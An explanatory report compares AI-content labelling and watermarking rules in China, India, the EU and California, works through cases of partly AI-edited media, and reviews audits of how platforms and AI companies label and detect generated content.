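| Provider's likely defence | The file is not the one it released | Feasibility, cost or the state of the art | Feasibility |
| Relevance after a crop | None for the provider | The mark should still be detectable | The mark should still be there |

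The European and Californian rules address what happens to a picture later, but before punishing a weak mark, a regulator must establish how strong it should have been. China's rule is narrower, but it can be applied quickly and with certainty.

The test itself would be easy to run. Suppose the Code required detectors to find 95% of watermarks after a crop to half the area. An authority could crop 100 marked pictures and run the detector. If the detector found 90 of the marks, the true rate would very probably lie between 83% and 94.5%, and the provider would have failed. If it found 93, the authority would need a larger sample. Checking a limit on false positives would take a few thousand unmarked pictures. Software can do all this in a day, so a performance rule with stated tests and thresholds could be nearly as enforceable as a rule on label height.

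Writing such numbers into law has risks. Providers could train their watermarks to pass the listed crops and neglect others, although an authority could reduce this risk by keeping the exact test settings secret. A fixed threshold would also go out of date, whereas a duty tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as the technology improves. Attacks change even faster, so a watermark that passed a removal test might fail a few months later against a new method.

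The Code leaves room for a compromise, because the AI Office can endorse benchmarks and later replace them without changing Article 50. Tests for ordinary handling could come first, since compression, cropping and screenshots change slowly and researchers already know how to measure their effects. For attacks, an authority could require regular attempts by independent testers, with published results, instead of setting a single passing score.

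## Content that is partly human and partly AI-made

A watermark can survive every test a regulator runs and still show only that AI had some part in a file. Many published works mix camera footage with AI output, and a label with two settings, "AI" or "not AI", describes them badly. Take three examples:

- A news photograph, 1920 by 1080 pixels, shows a scuffle at a protest. Someone uses an AI tool to remove a knife lying on the ground. The repainted patch is 144 pixels square, or 1% of the picture.
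- A genuine video shows a mayor giving a speech. The pictures are unchanged, but a clone of the mayor's voice now speaks different words.
- A 60-second montage about a flood has 48 seconds of camera footage and 12 seconds of generated footage, running from second 24 to second 36.

Labelling any of these "AI-generated" overstates what AI did, but leaving the label off hides it. Stating a percentage would not help much, because the edit that touches 1% of the picture could mislead people more than the montage that is 20% generated, if the knife was the point of the photograph and the generated footage only shows rain. In its submission on India's draft rules, WITNESS (2025) argued for telling people how content was made, because labelling it only as "AI" or "not AI" leads them to read the label as "fake" or "real".

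Disclosure rules in China, India and the EU depend on whether an edit changes the content's meaning, though they differ on which edits do. None of them sets a minimum share of AI content.

### The photograph without the knife

This picture raises two separate questions under EU law. The first is whether the provider of the editing tool must put a machine-readable mark in the file. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that AI-generated content mixed with human-made material can need a mark. They exempt standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the input, such as removing dust spots or red-eye, minor cropping and blurring faces. If removing an object changes the picture's meaning and substance, the picture needs a mark.

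That test is hard to build into software. The same tool can remove a litter bin or a knife from an image, and the provider does not know which removal matters to the story. A cautious provider will mark every removal, including trivial ones.

The second question is whether the newspaper must label the picture as a deepfake. The Commission says that removing a passer-by from the background, for example, may be too minor an edit to count, but warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic images may count. The newspaper's intention doesn't matter. The AI Act's editorial exemption lets publishers leave reviewed AI text unlabelled, but it doesn't cover pictures. A newspaper that removed the knife would have to label the photograph, most naturally with the EU icon that reads "AI" and "modified".

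According to Mondaq's summary, India's rules exempt routine or good-faith editing that does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent" the substance, context or meaning. *IT Act & Rules*, an FAQ from the ministry, MeitY, lists cropping, noise reduction, brightness correction and blurring number plates as outside the rules. It does not list object removal as either exempt or covered. Removing a knife from a scene should fail the good-faith test, while removing a bin should pass. *The fine print of perfection* (Bose, 2026) reports that platforms found the exemption ambiguous within weeks of its taking effect, and quotes a legal expert who called the definition "intentionally broad".

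India's definition is also broader than the EU's in that it covers material created or altered with any "computer resource". A retoucher who painted out the knife by hand in ordinary software could therefore fall under the Indian rules, but would have no duty under the AI Act.

China's Measures require a visible label from the services listed in its 2022 rules on "deep synthesis". For pictures of people, that list covers editing that significantly changes someone's identity features. A catch-all covers other services that can generate or significantly change information content. A tool that removes objects from pictures fits only the catch-all, and the Measures, unlike the Indian and European rules, have no list of harmless edits. Viewers can't tell from the label's wording whether a picture is wholly or partly AI-made, because a provider may choose "generated" or "synthesised" for any picture.

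### The mayor's cloned voice

All three systems cover cloned voices. China names voice imitation, and MeitY gives voice cloning as an example of synthetic content. The Commission says realistic speech in a specific person's voice needs a mark, and gives a podcast with cloned presenters as an example of a deepfake.

The rules are less clear about the form of the notice. The EU Code has separate rules for visual and audio deepfakes, and requires a spoken disclaimer only for audio ones. The mayor's video has real pictures and false sound, and the Code does not specify which group it belongs to. Treating it as an audio deepfake would give better protection, because an on-screen icon is lost when someone extracts the sound and sends it as a voice message. India's rules have the same gap, since they require a label on visual content and a spoken disclosure before audio.

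The voice-cloning tool produced only an audio file. Any metadata or spoken notice in that file can disappear when an editor lays the speech under the video and exports the result. An audio watermark would go into the new video with the sound. A checker that examined only the pictures would correctly find nothing AI-made in them, but would miss the cloned voice.

Dubbing is a harder case. Suppose the mayor really gave the speech, and a city office uses the cloned voice to dub it accurately into another language. India exempts computer use "solely" for purposes such as translation if it alters no "material part" of the original, but a new soundtrack is arguably a material part. The EU exempts AI translation of text from marking, but not realistic speech in a particular person's voice. It makes an exception for people with disabilities who communicate through a customised synthetic voice, because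 the technology conveys their own words.

### Twelve generated seconds in a minute

In the EU, the provider of the video generator must mark the 12 seconds. The Commission also lists composite clips that change how events appear as content that needs marking. Whether the whole montage is a deepfake depends on its use. The Commission does not count as a deepfake a science programme in which a presenter walks through real mountains while an AI-altered background shows glaciers retreating, but it would count generated footage that passes for a recording of the flood. If the film is both creative and informative, it is treated as informative and the ordinary labelling rules apply.

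The publisher must then choose between the Code's two worded icons: "modified", which suits the montage as a whole, and "generated", which suits the 12 seconds. A viewer who sees "modified" over real footage of a rescue might think AI changed the rescue.

India's large platforms must collect a declaration from uploaders, and MeitY's example is a field that reads "AI-generated: Yes/No". If the answer is yes, the notice must state that the content is AI-generated, according to SCC Online. Even an honest uploader can't use this field to say that only 12 seconds of a clip are AI-generated, so the platform has no basis for a more exact label. China's notice on a declared post also doesn't show where the AI content is.

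The table summarises the duties in each place. "Label" means a notice that people can see or hear.

| | China | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife removed by AI | Unclear, and depends on how significant the change is | Label if the edit materially alters the meaning | Mark by the provider if it changes the meaning, and a label if the result is a deepfake |
| Mayor's cloned voice | Label | Label | Mark and label |
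| 12 generated seconds of 60 | Label, and a declaration by the uploader | Label, and a yes-or-no declaration on large platforms | Mark on the generated footage, and a label if it passes for real |
| Same edits made by hand, without AI | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered by the AI Act |

### Who labels a borrowed clip

Suppose a teenager generates the 12 seconds of flood footage for fun and posts it, and a television station then cuts the clip into its montage. Under the AI Act, neither the teenager nor the station has to label it.

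The teenager is exempt because the Act does not bind people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The station is exempt because a deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, and the station only used a finished clip. The Commission describes a similar case, in which a broadcaster shows a private person's deepfake, and notes that other laws or professional codes may require a label. It also encourages broadcasters and platforms to preserve marks and inform viewers, but they cannot be fined for ignoring this encouragement.

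If an advertising agency had made the clip, the agency would have been a deployer and would have had to label it. An agency should also take proportionate steps, such as contract terms, to get its distributors to display the label. But it does not have to plan for sharing beyond the audience it could reasonably foresee, so the duty weakens when strangers pass the clip on.

Deepfakes generated before 2 August 2026 need no label, even if someone publishes them later. A station could lawfully use unlabelled flood footage generated in July 2026 that December, although the Commission encourages it to add a label. For AI-written text on public matters, the requirement depends on when the text is published.

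China requires uploaders to declare AI-made content, and India requires platforms to ask uploaders about it. Both rules apply when a clip is posted, so they cover the teenager and anyone who reposts it. For reposts, they work only if the person knows that AI made the footage, and someone who finds an unmarked clip in a group chat may not. India partly allows for this by requiring platforms to verify uploaders' answers.

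India's threshold for a large platform is 5 million registered users in the country, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. A station that airs the clip is not a platform handling other people's uploads. The government has issued separate advisories to publishers. Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026) reports that a November advisory asked streaming services and digital news publishers to time-stamp visuals and take more care with AI-generated content, less than two weeks after similar directions to private satellite television channels.

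The EU's Digital Services Act could partly cover edits made without AI. It lists prominent markings on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures that the largest platforms may take to reduce systemic risks. The provision covers manipulation by any means, including painting a knife out of an image by hand. But marking is optional, and the provision sets no rule for individual posts.

### Watermarks that locate the AI part

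An ordinary watermark detector gives one answer for the whole file. Meta's Watermark Anything, the WAM model in Google's comparison with SynthID, gives an answer for every pixel. It works in three steps:

- The embedder adds a faint signal to the picture, and the tool keeps the signal only in chosen regions.
- The extractor estimates, for each pixel, whether the signal is present and which 32 bits it carries.
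- Software groups pixels with matching bits, which gives a map of the marked regions and a message for each one.

Two AI tools could therefore each mark their own part of a picture. A camera company could also mark the entire photograph, so that an area repainted later appears as a hole in the mark. This would reveal the edit that removed the knife even if the editing tool added no mark of its own. But a hole can have other causes, such as heavy blurring or a smooth area that never held much signal.

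Small regions are the weak point. Meta's researchers reported in 2024 that they could recover separate messages, with less than one wrong bit in 32, from several regions of a 256 by 256 pixel picture, each covering no more than a tenth of it (about 81 by 81 pixels). The extractor shrinks larger pictures to 256 by 256, where the patch over the knife would be only about 19 by 34 pixels, or about a tenth of that area.

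In the simple model used earlier for crops, the detection score depends on the share *a* of the picture that the mark covers. If the detector examines only the marked part, the score is √*a* times the full score, as after a crop. If it averages over the whole picture, the unmarked area adds noise but no signal, and the score falls to *a* times the full score.

The table applies this to a strong watermark that would score 12 if it covered everything, with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

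| Share of the work that carries the mark | Detected by averaging over everything | Detected by examining only the marked part |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, like the montage | 25% | 99% |
| 10% | 3% | 76% |
| 1%, like the patch over the knife | 0.1% | 3% |

The last column is optimistic because a real detector is not told which region to check. Each extra region it checks adds a chance of a false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold.

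Further editing lowers these rates again. Most of WAM's marks survived everyday edits in Google's tests, but those marks covered the whole picture. A crop, resize or compression that a full-size mark can survive may leave too little signal in a patch. MaskWM, an academic scheme from 2025, has a version designed to hide and read marks in small regions, but the amount of evidence in a tiny patch still limits any scheme.

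AI-made passages are easier to locate in sound. AudioSeal, a speech watermark that Meta also published in 2024, has a detector that gives a result for each sample of the recording. In its developers' tests, when only one second of the speech was AI-made, the stretch the detector flagged overlapped the true one by 99%, compared with 35% for an older scheme. One second of audio contains thousands of samples, so even a short insertion gives the detector plenty of evidence. A detector like this could find the mayor's cloned sentences inside an otherwise genuine speech.

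Google already offers something similar to the public. Since December 2025, the Gemini app has been able to report which seconds of an uploaded video contain SynthID, and whether the mark is in the sound or the pictures. For the montage, "pictures, seconds 24 to 36" would be far more useful than "AI-generated", but this works only if those seconds came from a tool that Gemini recognises.

Many AI editors also make a map unhelpful. If someone asks a general image model to remove the knife, the model may redraw the entire picture, and its watermark then covers every pixel. The map would correctly mark every pixel as new, but it would not show where the knife had been.

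### Records of what was changed

C2PA metadata can describe what an edit changed. When the station's editor builds the montage in software that supports C2PA, the new manifest can list the generated clip as a component and record the action that placed it. Each action can include a source type and the regions it changed. A region can be an area of the frame, a span of time or a single track of a video. A record could therefore show that AI repainted a particular rectangle, or that it replaced the soundtrack and left the pictures unchanged.

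These region entries are optional, so software can comply by recording only that someone edited the picture with AI. The EU Code encourages providers to record the type of operation, such as object removal, but recommends combining several operations into one marker to limit complexity. A single marker could then cover both colour correction and the removal of a knife from the picture.

Later edits make the coordinates harder to use. If the patch over the knife starts at column 1,000 and an editor crops the photograph to its central 608 columns, the patch then starts at column 344. A checker has to work out this shift from the crop's position, if the software recorded it. If the crop removes the whole patch, the history still shows an AI edit, although all the remaining pixels came from the camera.

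The Code (Bontcheva et al.) lets detection tools report how much of the content is AI-made and where the changes are, but suggests tiered access so that this detail does not confuse ordinary users. Its drafters also plan a layer behind the EU icon that people could open to see what AI changed, such as a face. Signatories are already encouraged to provide one.

### A label for twelve seconds

The Code's optional label for deepfake segments appears only while the AI-made part is on screen, so viewers can identify that part without a detector.

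Suppose a viewer cuts a random 15-second clip from the montage. The clip can start anywhere from second 0 to second 45, and it contains some generated footage if it starts between seconds 9 and 36, which happens 60% of the time. The table compares three ways of labelling the original.

| When the label is on screen | Clips with generated footage that show a label | Clips of camera footage only that show a label |
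|---|---|---|
| First 2 seconds | 0% | 11% |
| All 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Seconds 24 to 36 | 100% | 0% |

With an opening label, the clips that show the notice contain nothing AI-made, and the generated footage always circulates without one. A label throughout the video appears in every clip, but it also marks the real rescue as AI. Only the segment label marks the generated footage and leaves the real footage unmarked, but it is the easiest to crop out, because an editor has to check just 12 seconds for a visible gap in the picture.

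It works less well for the other two examples. A still photograph has no duration, so its label can only go near the edit, where it would draw attention to an empty patch of ground. The mayor's synthetic voice can alternate with real speech every few seconds, and a label that flashed on and off would be hard to follow.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

In May 2024, Meta began placing a "Made with AI" label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts when it detected industry-standard signals in the file or when users declared AI content. The label reduced records of even small edits to a yes or no, and photographers soon complained that it was marking real photographs. The former White House photographer Pete Souza found it on one of his pictures of a basketball game. The photography site PetaPixel found that removing a single speck with Photoshop's generative fill was enough to trigger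 the label.

When AI had filled in part of a picture, the metadata was accurate, but Meta's "Made with AI" label wrongly suggested that AI had made the whole picture. On 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. That September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, and kept it in view for content it detected as fully generated.

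The new wording caused less offence because it is true of almost anything, but that also means it tells a viewer less. Putting the notice in the menu protects a photographer who has removed a speck. It also hides the notice on the protest photograph, because the file can record that AI removed something but not whether the object mattered.

Practice varies between platforms. CJID's *Can We Trust AI Labels*, from a West African journalism organisation, reports that Meta's panel now shows whether AI created or only modified the content. LinkedIn puts a badge on images with Content Credentials, and users can open it to see whether the maker used generative AI, which camera or software produced the image and who issued the credentials. TikTok and YouTube ask creators to declare synthetic or significantly altered media. CJID also finds that platforms still flag some authentic or lightly edited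 media as fully AI-generated.

### Weighing the two errors

A platform that labels a real photograph as AI harms the photographer and gives people a reason to dismiss a true event. A platform that leaves the altered protest photograph unlabelled lets it pass as evidence. The balance depends on how often an edit matters. Let *p* be the share of AI-edited pictures in which the edit changes the meaning, *F* the harm of a misleading label on a harmless edit and *M* the harm of a missing label on a serious one. Labelling everything does less harm than labelling nothing when:

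- *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If 5% of edits matter, labelling everything is worthwhile only if a missing label is at least 19 times as harmful as a misleading one. That probably isn't true for holiday pictures but might be for a photograph of a possible crime, so a single platform-wide policy will be wrong for many posts.

Labels can also make people doubt genuine content. CJID describes a survey of 1,300 people by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Centre for Information Security, Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute, in which labels made people more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. That caution would be useful for the protest photograph but harmful for a genuine picture with a speck removed, so *F* is larger than a photographer's annoyance.

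A more specific label, such as "AI removed an object at the lower left", is true whether the removed object was the speck or the knife, and it does little harm to an honest photographer. *F* therefore becomes small, and the platform can show the label far more often. Viewers or a competing newspaper can then ask for the original.

The people most likely to benefit from such a notice are the least likely to get one, because someone who removes a knife from a picture to deceive viewers can save a copy without the record of the edit, while a photographer who removes a speck has no reason to. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many services rely on, and that platforms seem to accept low detection rates and leave disclosure to users. A platform that labels only what the metadata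 reveals will therefore label mostly honest edits. For pictures that spread as news, it would do better to ask the publisher for the camera original, since a comparison would show that the knife was missing whether AI or a person removed it.

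## What tests of platforms and AI companies found

Platforms fail to label much of the AI content people post, even when it comes straight from a large company's tool. Journalists have measured this by making pictures and videos with AI tools, posting them from ordinary accounts and counting how many were labeled.

### Test posts on five platforms

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first audit over three weeks in the autumn of 2025. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own in-app tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling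 would improve over time.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos it made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram did better than before. The table shows Indicator's rates alongside IPTC's (2026) analysis of which companies' files each platform recognised.

| Platform | AI content labelled | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
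| LinkedIn | 67% | Everything from Google and OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Files from OpenAI and Meta, but not from Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, nothing from Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Nothing from Meta |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some images from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best platforms, each recognised files from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored 67%. Each missed a different company's files, so a platform that combined their readers would have labelled nearly everything in the test.

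Instagram did worst, even though its owner, Meta, makes one of the image generators tested. It appears to check the IPTC metadata field but not C2PA manifests, so it could not recognise pictures from Google or OpenAI. If Meta's tool made a third of the 105 images, Instagram also missed more than half of Meta's pictures.

These rates are closer to the best case than to a typical result, because Indicator used generators from companies that had promised to mark their output and platforms that had promised to label it, and was not trying to deceive anyone. When *Southern Metropolis Daily* used cheap removal tools on its pictures in China, the platforms stopped labelling them.

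### Videos already in circulation

Test posts show how platforms treat a known file, but not how often ordinary users label their own videos. For the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) collected 12,315 videos with hashtags such as #ai and #aivideo from TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Kuipers then took 154 labelled and 154 unlabelled videos from each platform and judged by hand whether the platform's rules required a label.

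| | TikTok | YouTube Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos collected | 6,276 | 6,039 |
| Videos with an AI label | 37% | 52% |
| Labelled videos that needed the label | 98% | 32% |
| Unlabelled videos that needed one | 48% | 19% |
| Videos needing a label that had one | 54% | 65% |

The last row corrects for the sampling. Kuipers reports 67% for TikTok and 63% for YouTube, from samples in which half the videos had labels. Only 37% of the videos collected from TikTok had labels, so unlabelled videos should count for more, which lowers TikTok's rate to 54%.

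YouTube's 32% looks worse than it is, because nearly all the unnecessary labels were accurate. They were on clearly unrealistic AI-made videos, which YouTube exempts. TikTok requires a label on such videos, and they account for 85% of the labels missing there. The other missing labels matter more, because some of them belong on videos that use a real person's likeness or alter footage of real events. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of Instagram Reels, TikTok, X and YouTube Shorts, addresses this difference by starting from what EU law expects platforms to label and examining deepfakes as a separate group.

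TikTok had applied the label to only 1.5% of the videos, and creators had added the rest. All of these creators had also used an AI hashtag, so they were not hiding that their videos were AI-generated. Someone passing off a generated flood as real footage would not use #aivideo, so Kuipers's method would miss the video.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI-generated.

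### Where the labels get lost

Some generators add no mark that a platform could read. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in 2025, the version for software developers put neither the visible logo nor Content Credentials on its videos. In Indicator's March test, pictures from Meta's generator also lacked Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The generator did write the plain IPTC field, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not pick it up. The IPTC recommends that every generator write both the IPTC field and Content Credentials.

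Other marks disappear during upload. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, confirmed that its manifest named OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. Every platform removed the manifest, and only YouTube told viewers anything. A test of one video cannot show how often this happens, and the platforms had made different promises. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

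A platform can read a video's manifest, label the post and then discard the manifest, so its own viewers still see the label. But if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has no manifest to read. Indicator also found that the device it used to post a file affected whether a label appeared.

A platform's software can also fail to read a mark that arrives intact. Google and OpenAI both wrote C2PA manifests in March 2026, but they used different versions of the specification, and Pinterest's software could handle only OpenAI's simpler one. Platforms could not use Sora's invisible watermark in 2025 because OpenAI kept the detector for internal use.

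A platform may also read the mark without showing viewers a noticeable label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. In the *Post*'s test, YouTube put its notice in the video's description, which viewers have to open, and described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI. Kuipers found the same arrangement in a sample of 6,039 YouTube Shorts. Only 25 had a label in the video player, or 0.8% of those with a label.

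### How the losses multiply

A viewer sees a label only if it gets through every stage, so the rates multiply:

- share of AI content with a label that viewers see = share marked × share still marked when the platform checks × share whose mark the platform reads × share whose label is in view

Suppose people post 1,000 AI-generated pictures, including the one of the flooded street. The rates below are invented, and none looks disastrous by itself.

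| Stage | Share that gets through | Pictures left | Final number if only this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator adds a mark | 90% | 900 | 280 |
| The mark is still there when the platform checks | 80% | 720 | 315 |
| The platform reads that kind of mark | 70% | 504 | 360 |
| The label is on the post, not in a menu | 50% | 252 | 504 |

Only a quarter of the pictures, 252 in all, end up with a visible label. Making every generator mark its output, the focus of most legislation, would add 28. Moving the label out of the menu would double the original 252 and needs no new technology. For 90% of the pictures to have a visible label, the four stages would need an average success rate above 97%.

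Indicator found a label of some kind on about half of its test files on YouTube. If YouTube still put only 0.8% of its labels in the player, as in Kuipers's sample, about one test file in 250 would have had a label that viewers could see without opening the description. This rough calculation only illustrates how much a label's position matters, because the two studies used different videos at different times.

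The stages depend on one another, although the formula might suggest otherwise. In March 2026 LinkedIn recognised every file from Google and none from Meta, so the 67% average did not describe its performance on either company's files. This makes the problem easier to fix than four random losses would be, because a single software update can raise recognition of a company's files from 0% to nearly 100%.

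An adversary needs to defeat only one stage. If a platform reads only metadata, a screenshot of the flooded street reduces the second rate to zero, which makes the final number zero whatever the other rates are.

### The companies' own checkers

If a post has no label, a viewer can still check the file with the AI company's own detector, if the company offers one. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, published on 12 August 2026, ten days after detection duties began in the EU and California, reported a test that the publication ran with WITNESS. It covered thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law as it then stood, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Across 243 tests, only one of the six detectors they found recognised every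 image from its own company's tool.

That is a strict standard, because a detector that missed one image failed just as one that missed dozens did. The count therefore shows how many tools were perfect, but not how often the others were wrong. Some of the seven companies without a detector may have been late rather than unwilling to provide one. Even so, all seven had known for many months that the duty was coming, and a reader with a suspicious picture in August could not have used their tools to check it.

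OpenAI's and Meta's checking tools have gaps. OpenAI's checker accepted still images and audio but not video when the European Broadcasting Union reviewed it (EBU, 2026). Meta released a public scanner for its own watermark, Content Seal, in the summer of 2026. The EBU reports that Reuters tested the scanner in July and found that it missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop could destroy the signal.

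Heavy crops weaken watermarks, but a checker that fails after a crop will also fail on many copies made with no intent to deceive. The EBU also saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. This single observation gives no failure rate, although a photograph of a screen is one of the conversions the EU Code lists.

### Advertisements

Advertisers know how they made their own pictures, so a missing notice in an advertisement usually means nobody added one. In 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. Its detector flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, and only two of them disclosed the use of AI (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company judged about 70% of the AI media to be realistic in style.

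Resemble AI profits when people worry about unlabelled AI content, and its detector must have made some mistakes. But mistakes cannot explain the result, because even if half of the flags were wrong, two disclosures among the remaining 1,700 or so files would be only about 0.1%. The figure does not measure lawbreaking, since the EU's labelling duty for images covers deepfakes but not, for instance, every generated background behind a product.

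The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks election advertising in the United States, had identified 220 political advertisements made at least partly with AI by 11 October 2026. Campaigns had spent more than $137 million on them, compared with less than $50,000 on AI advertisements in 2024, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Only 27% had a disclaimer, according to *$137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Ads Ahead of Midterms* (Gil, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, put spending at $187 million.

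The true disclosure rate is probably lower than 27%. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) covers advertisements found through news reports, the group's own monitoring and a search for AI disclaimers. The search easily finds labelled advertisements, but an unlabelled one is included only if a journalist or researcher notices the AI.

Disclosure also became rarer as the election approached. In early September, about 51 of the 164 advertisements on the list (31%) had a disclaimer. By 11 October the list had grown by 56 advertisements, but only eight or nine of these had a disclaimer, bringing the total to 59 or 60. The unlabelled advertisements in the September list made up 69% of the total but 78% of the spending, so viewers were even less likely to see a disclaimer than the count of advertisements suggests.

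These figures are not compliance rates. Gil notes that 30 states require AI disclosures in political advertisements, and the United States has no federal rule. Some advertisements used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, but nearly half showed deepfakes of real politicians. In one from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, a generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivered a monologue that Talarico never gave.

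The exceptions are already in dispute. In August, the New York State Democratic Party complained to the state's Board of Elections that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, had run deceptive AI advertisements without the disclosure that state law requires. His campaign replied that satirical advertisements do not need disclosure. A sponsor who can call an attack ad satire can avoid the label without editing the ad.

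### What viewers infer from a missing label

When platforms label only some AI content, people may take the rest for real. Kuipers connects the missing labels on TikTok and YouTube with the "implied truth effect", a finding from research on fact-checking. In a 2020 study by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, people who saw warnings on some false news headlines judged the other false headlines more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

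That experiment was about whether headlines were true, not whether AI had made a picture, so it does not show how large the effect is for AI labels. The inference is partly reasonable, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a feed has 1,000 posts, 200 of them AI-made, and 20 of those 200 are meant to deceive. The platform labels 120 of the 180 harmless AI posts but none of the deceptive ones, because the people who posted them removed the marks.

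| | With no labels | Among the 880 unlabelled posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a post is AI-made | 20% | 9% |
| Chance that a post is AI-made and meant to deceive | 2% | 2.3% |

Viewers are right to think that an unlabelled post is less likely to be AI-made, but wrong to think that it is less likely to be deceptive, because the labels have removed only harmless posts from the unlabelled group. Better labelling of honest content makes this mistake more tempting, since it keeps lowering the share of unlabelled posts that are AI-made while slightly raising the share that are deceptive.

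The *Post* cites research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, who found that an AI label was effective at telling people that content was fake. The effect of labels on how people see unlabelled posts remains uncertain. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent and incomplete labelling could have unexpected consequences for trust online.

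Pennycook's result with verified headlines suggests that marking some genuine photographs as well could help. Viewers would then see posts labelled as AI, posts confirmed as camera originals, and posts of unknown origin, and would have less reason to assume that the unknown ones are real. Signed camera manifests could provide the confirmation.
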